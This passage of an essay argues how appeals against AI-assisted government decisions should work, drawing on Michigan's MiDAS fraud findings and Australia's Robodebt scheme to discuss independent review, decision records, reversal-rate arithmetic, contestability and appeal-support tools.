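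A reviewer with the power to decide must also look at the evidence afresh. A weak reviewer asks whether the first decision was reasonable, and her rulings tend to repeat its wording. In a disability benefits case summarised by Midpage, a case-law site, the US Social Security Administration had excluded doctors' reports because its investigators said fraud was involved. The court held that claimants must have a chance to rebut that assertion. Higher courts often ask only whether a decision was lawful and reasonable, which is acceptable if someone has already examined the facts properly.

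An agency should pause a decision's harmful effects while an appeal is open. Michigan took Bauserman's tax refund in June 2015, while his protest was still undecided, and three months later declared its own findings "null and void". A pause would have helped in every case where a successful appeal led to a refund. Some people will spend money the agency could have recovered, but the agency can limit this by making the pause automatic for a limited time and asking the reviewer to lift it if there is a specific risk. According to MIRS News, a judge in a later Michigan lawsuit paused collection from claimants who were appealing.

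Last, the remedy has to undo the harm. Patti Jo Cahoo alleged that she was evicted after losing new benefits because of a false fraud finding, and a refund would not give her back her home. A good remedy repays the money with interest, corrects the file, withdraws any report to other agencies and covers losses the decision caused. If the agency repays her but leaves the wrong entry in its database, it may accuse her again the next time she claims. Michigan gave Bauserman and Broe their money back, but its Supreme Court still held that people in their position could sue for damages, because existing law offered no adequate remedy for the denial of a fair process.

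A charity that uses AI to decide who gets a free lawyer also needs all eight parts, but on a smaller scale and within days. To pause the harm, a duty lawyer could protect the applicant's court deadline while a colleague reconsiders the refusal.

### A reviewer who starts from the same draft

Suppose the system's summary omits a letter from the claimant's doctor. The official reads the summary, finds the draft convincing and stops the benefit. If the appeal reviewer works from the same summary and draft, she will probably miss the letter too, even if she is senior, careful and free to disagree.

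In Michigan's staff-assisted fraud cases, adding a person did not help much if that person accepted the same averaged wages and carried the error forward. Of the first 6,872 staff-assisted findings that the agency reversed, 72% had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed another 15% after contacting the claimant and learning something new, and in 7.5% it had received the relevant information after the original decision.

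The appeal reviewer should therefore begin with the claimant's statement and the original documents, and write down a provisional result before opening the draft. She should read the draft afterwards, because she has to explain what went wrong and whether the fault could affect other people. A second AI system is no substitute for this review. It may avoid some of the first system's mistakes, but not if it receives the same incomplete file. The reviewer should not report to the manager whose team made the decision.

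Starting again takes longer than checking a draft, but it is more practical at the appeal stage because only a small share of cases get that far, and the person appealing has usually identified the part of the decision she disputes.

### The decision record and who may see it

An appeal reviewer can reconstruct an AI-assisted decision only if the agency saved the records behind it at the time. Rerunning the file through the system is a poor substitute because the output may differ.

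| What to keep | What it lets a reviewer find out | Should the appellant see it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System version and instructions | Whether a known fault affected the case | The version and the system's purpose; the full instructions if they are in dispute |
| The question or case file as the system received it | Whether a document was missing or unreadable | Yes, without other people's private data |
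| Sources retrieved | Whether the system used an old or irrelevant rule | Yes |
| The draft | What the official started from | Normally yes for an agency; disputed for a court |
| Edits | Whether the official changed anything, and what | As for the draft |
| The reviewer | Whether she had authority and no conflict of interest | Her name, or her role if there is a safety risk |
| Time spent | Whether she could have read the file | On request |

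The time an official spends on a review is better evidence of a bad review than of a good one. An official who approved a 60-page file in 40 seconds did not read it, but one who had it open for 40 minutes may have been away from their desk.

An organisation needs to know who reviewed each decision, both to assign blame and to find the decisions of a reviewer who turns out to be unreliable. The ICO wants organisations to be able to re-review or overturn those decisions. It also wants the log to show what reviewers considered when they made their final decision.

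These items describe one case. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" that records each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A reviewer could then see, for example, that the version used in March had failed a test on medical evidence. Under Caputo's scheme, a model change that effectively changes the rule being applied would need its own legal process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. That deference is risky for individuals, because a system can pass its audit with 95% accuracy and still be wrong about the person in front of the court.

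Agencies will object that parts of the record are confidential, and some parts are. A file may contain a former partner's address or an informant's name, which the agency can remove. The agency may also fear that showing how it detects fraud will help people evade detection. That can justify withholding the general method, but not the facts used against the appellant. Vendors claim trade secrecy for models, data and instructions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) points out that such secrecy has much the same effect on the public as a model too complex to understand, because in both cases people can't connect the result to reasons. A tribunal can examine the disputed material privately and disclose what the appellant needs.

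Courts have a stronger objection to disclosing drafts. Judges traditionally keep their drafts and notes private so that they can try out a view, change their minds and speak frankly with their clerks. If losing parties could demand every draft, judges might write less down or hide their doubts. American agencies claim a similar but weaker protection for their internal deliberations.

I think this objection applies to the judge's edits and notes, but not to what the system was given or what it retrieved. A list of the documents and laws behind a summary reveals nothing about the judge's thinking. The draft is a harder case because people could work out her edits by comparing it with the final ruling. A court could keep the draft sealed and let an appeal court open it for a specific reason, such as an order that names someone who was never in the case.

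The published ruling must still justify every step of the decision without relying on the logs. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, hold that each step must be justifiable so that the parties can test it through the appeal courts.

### How many errors appeals correct

Even a well-run appeal system reaches few of the people it is meant for. A hypothetical agency that makes 10,000 decisions and gets 8% of them wrong makes 800 errors. If 10% of the people affected by those errors appeal, there are 80 appeals, and if 60% of those succeed, the agency corrects 48 errors and leaves the other 752 in place.

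In the table, the success rate and the appeal rate increase first separately and then together. The last row uses the original rates and adds a search for similar cases.

| Assumption | Errors corrected out of 800 |
| --- | --- |
| 10% appeal and 60% of them win | 48 |
| 10% appeal and 90% win | 72 |
| 20% appeal and 60% win | 96 |
| 20% appeal and 90% win | 144 |
| 10% appeal, 60% win, and a search finds 90% of the 400 errors that share one cause | About 384 |

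Better hearings help the people who already appeal, and clearer notices help more here. If many errors share a cause, searching for other cases with the same error helps far more than either.

Michigan's actual figures are similar to the first row. The agency resolved 4,955 fraud cases from the MiDAS period through appeals, and another 62,784 were never appealed, so appeals settled about 7% of the findings. Even if every appeal had succeeded, they would account for only about a tenth of the findings that were eventually overturned.

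#### Why reversal rates are not error rates

The share of appeals an agency loses depends partly on who appeals, so it is a poor measure of the quality of the agency's decisions, though officials often cite it as one. Suppose that in the invented agency 2% of the 9,200 people with correct decisions also appeal, and 5% of those appeals succeed. The agency then receives 264 appeals in total and loses 57, a reversal rate of about 22%. If only 1% of those people appeal, the reversal rate rises to 31%, although the agency's error rate is still 8%.

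Michigan's published rates also depend on what each one counts. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that judges upheld the agency in 8% of fraud appeals and 21% of other appeals. Those figures would suggest a reversal rate much higher than 41%, which is the share of all its appealed decisions that the agency says judges reversed or modified in the year to September 2016. The periods may differ, and the cases in the audit that were not upheld included some that judges dismissed or sent back, which the 41% probably leaves out.

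A reversal does not always mean that the first official made a mistake. The agency notes that people often bring new facts to a hearing. The claimant might produce her doctor's letter for the first time there. The original decision was then wrong about her but may have been reasonable given what was in the file. An agency that wants to know its error rate has to recheck a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody has challenged.

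It should still study its reversals closely. It can't work out from them how many errors there are, but a single reversal can reveal an error that affects thousands of people.

### Reopening similar cases after Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with the same kind of averaging as MiDAS. From 2016, people who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal began to win rulings that questioned its legal basis. On 8 March 2017, tribunal member Professor Terry Carney gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The minister later responsible for dealing with the aftermath said that the government could have appealed or changed its policy, but did neither. According to his account in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the later public inquiry counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal had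 ruled on the use of averaging.

That inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and kept averaging, according to The Canberra Times. Not appealing also suited the government, because decisions at this level of the tribunal were not made public, and an appeal to the next level would have exposed them.

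A successful appeal therefore cancelled only that person's debt, and everyone else went on paying. The Federal Court did not find the scheme unlawful until 2019. By then the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, and it settled for A$1.2 billion the following year (The New Daily, 2023).

The tribunal's rulings were about the method, so they applied to everyone whose debt depended on it. An agency should therefore ask one question after every successful appeal: could the same cause have produced other wrong decisions? If an official simply misread a date, probably not. If the cause was a rule in the software, a faulty data feed, an outdated source or a model that ignores scanned letters, the answer is yes, and the agency should act without waiting for more appeals:

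1. Search the decision records for every case with the same version, rule or source.
2. Pause collection and other harmful effects in those cases.
3. Reopen them, starting with the people who have lost most.
4. Write to everyone affected, including those whose deadline has passed.
5. Publish the ruling without the appellant's name.

The best argument against this is that one tribunal member can be wrong, and another may decide the same point differently. An agency that disagrees is entitled to appeal and get an authoritative answer. It should have to appeal or comply within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and keep the pause in place until the higher court rules on any appeal.

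Cost is a weaker objection. Michigan reopened more than 60,000 findings within about two years of switching off its automatic decisions, and it would have had far fewer to reopen if it had acted on the first appeals it lost.

A legal information service can do this on a smaller scale. If one tenant shows that the chatbot gave her a 20-day deadline, staff can search recent conversations for the same passage of source text and contact anyone who left a phone number.

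Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations are meant to stop officials ignoring tribunal rulings. Another calls for a legal framework for automated government decisions with a clear path to review, as The Standard reports. The Australian Government says it accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Progress on the framework has been slow, and Australian MP Chaney (2026) was still calling for one in March 2026.

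### Is an explanation enough to contest a decision?

Scholars disagree about what a person needs to overturn a decision that a machine made or shaped. Many have hoped that explanations would help. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have changed the result, such as "You would have got the loan if you had earned €2,000 more." Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that explanations help when people compare them with common sense. If an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances, she can reasonably suspect that the model is faulty.

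Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reply that an odd explanation is weak evidence because it shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near her case. The model may be wrong about people who ask for €50,000 and right about her, who asked for €20,000, so the bank has no reason to change her result. They also distinguish contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse, which means accepting the decision as correct and learning how to qualify next time. Advice to earn more money, for example, is recourse, and it doesn't help someone who was already entitled to the loan.

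They define a wrong decision in two ways. Let y be the truth about a person, which is 1 if she committed fraud and 0 if she didn't. Let p(x) be the true probability of fraud given the facts x about her, and let τ be the level of certainty the agency demands. The decision the facts support is then:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The agency bases its decision on an estimate of p and the facts it has on file, and either can be wrong. Suppose it requires 95% certainty that a claimant committed fraud. A claimant can object that the decision is false (it differs from y) if she did not commit fraud. If the facts of her case support a probability of only 60%, she can object that the decision was unjustified (it differs from d(x)), even if nobody can ever establish what she intended.

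According to Freiesleben and colleagues, three kinds of evidence should make a decision-maker reverse a result by its own standards:

- Equally good models disagree about the person.
- The decision used a wrong fact, and correcting it changes the result.
- The decision ignored a fact that overrides the others.

The second describes the welder, whose $500 a week was an artifact of averaging. The third describes the doctor's letter. The first has a parallel in language models, although the paper is about statistical predictions. If an agency runs the same file through its system ten times and gets six refusals and four approvals, the refusal deserves little weight. The split could also mean that the case is close, and then a person has to decide it anyway.

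This is the better account of what wins an appeal, but it has two limits. First, it holds decision-makers to their own standards and deliberately does not question those standards. A welfare recipient who correctly argued that the law did not let the government base a debt on an average was challenging the standard itself. Second, legal questions such as whether a worker had good cause to quit have no hidden true answer for a model to estimate.

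Explanations are still necessary because the welder can't correct the $500 unless someone tells him that the decision depended on it. A good explanation identifies the facts to check, so the person can look for evidence in the record.

Abiri values explanations for a different reason. He cites research showing that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when they receive reasons they can understand. He recommends short, plain letters, an impartial second look, published timelines and remedies that repair "both outcomes and rules". But acceptance is desirable only if the decision is right, and a fluent AI-written letter may persuade a wronged claimant that she has no case. An agency should therefore test its letters by giving people some that contain a known error and counting how many people notice it.

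### AI that helps people appeal

Software that reads decision letters could make many more appeals possible. It could show a claimant her deadline, list the documents the decision relied on, compare them with her file, and flag evidence the decision didn't mention, such as a doctor's letter. It could then draft a statement for her to correct. Caputo argues more generally that the AI that lets agencies process masses of claims can also let people who oversee or contest those decisions examine large records cheaply. He presents this as a proposal that would need testing in each field.

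Suppose such a tool triples the number of appeals at the invented agency, and the success rate among people with wrong decisions falls from 60% to 50% because some of the new appeals are poorly prepared. The agency now corrects 120 errors instead of 48, but it also has to hear 792 appeals instead of 264, since people with correct decisions use the tool too. Without more reviewers, everyone waits longer. FOX 17 reports that Michigan's appeal backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, before anyone had such help.

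An agency might respond to a long queue of appeals by having AI sort them or draft the rulings as well, which would bring back the problem of the shared draft. It would do better to use the claimants' statements to find faults that many cases share and reopen those cases in bulk, which would also shorten the queue.

The tool can also harm its user by inventing a legal authority, missing her strongest ground or leading her to admit something damaging in writing. It should work only from her file and approved summaries of the rules. If the appeal is her only chance to put her case, an adviser should read the statement before she files it. The tool should never delay filing. In many systems, she can protect the deadline by filing a short note with the words "I appeal" and add the argument later.

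An agency can provide some of this help without AI. If every decision letter listed the documents the agency had considered, the claimant could see for herself that her doctor's letter was missing.
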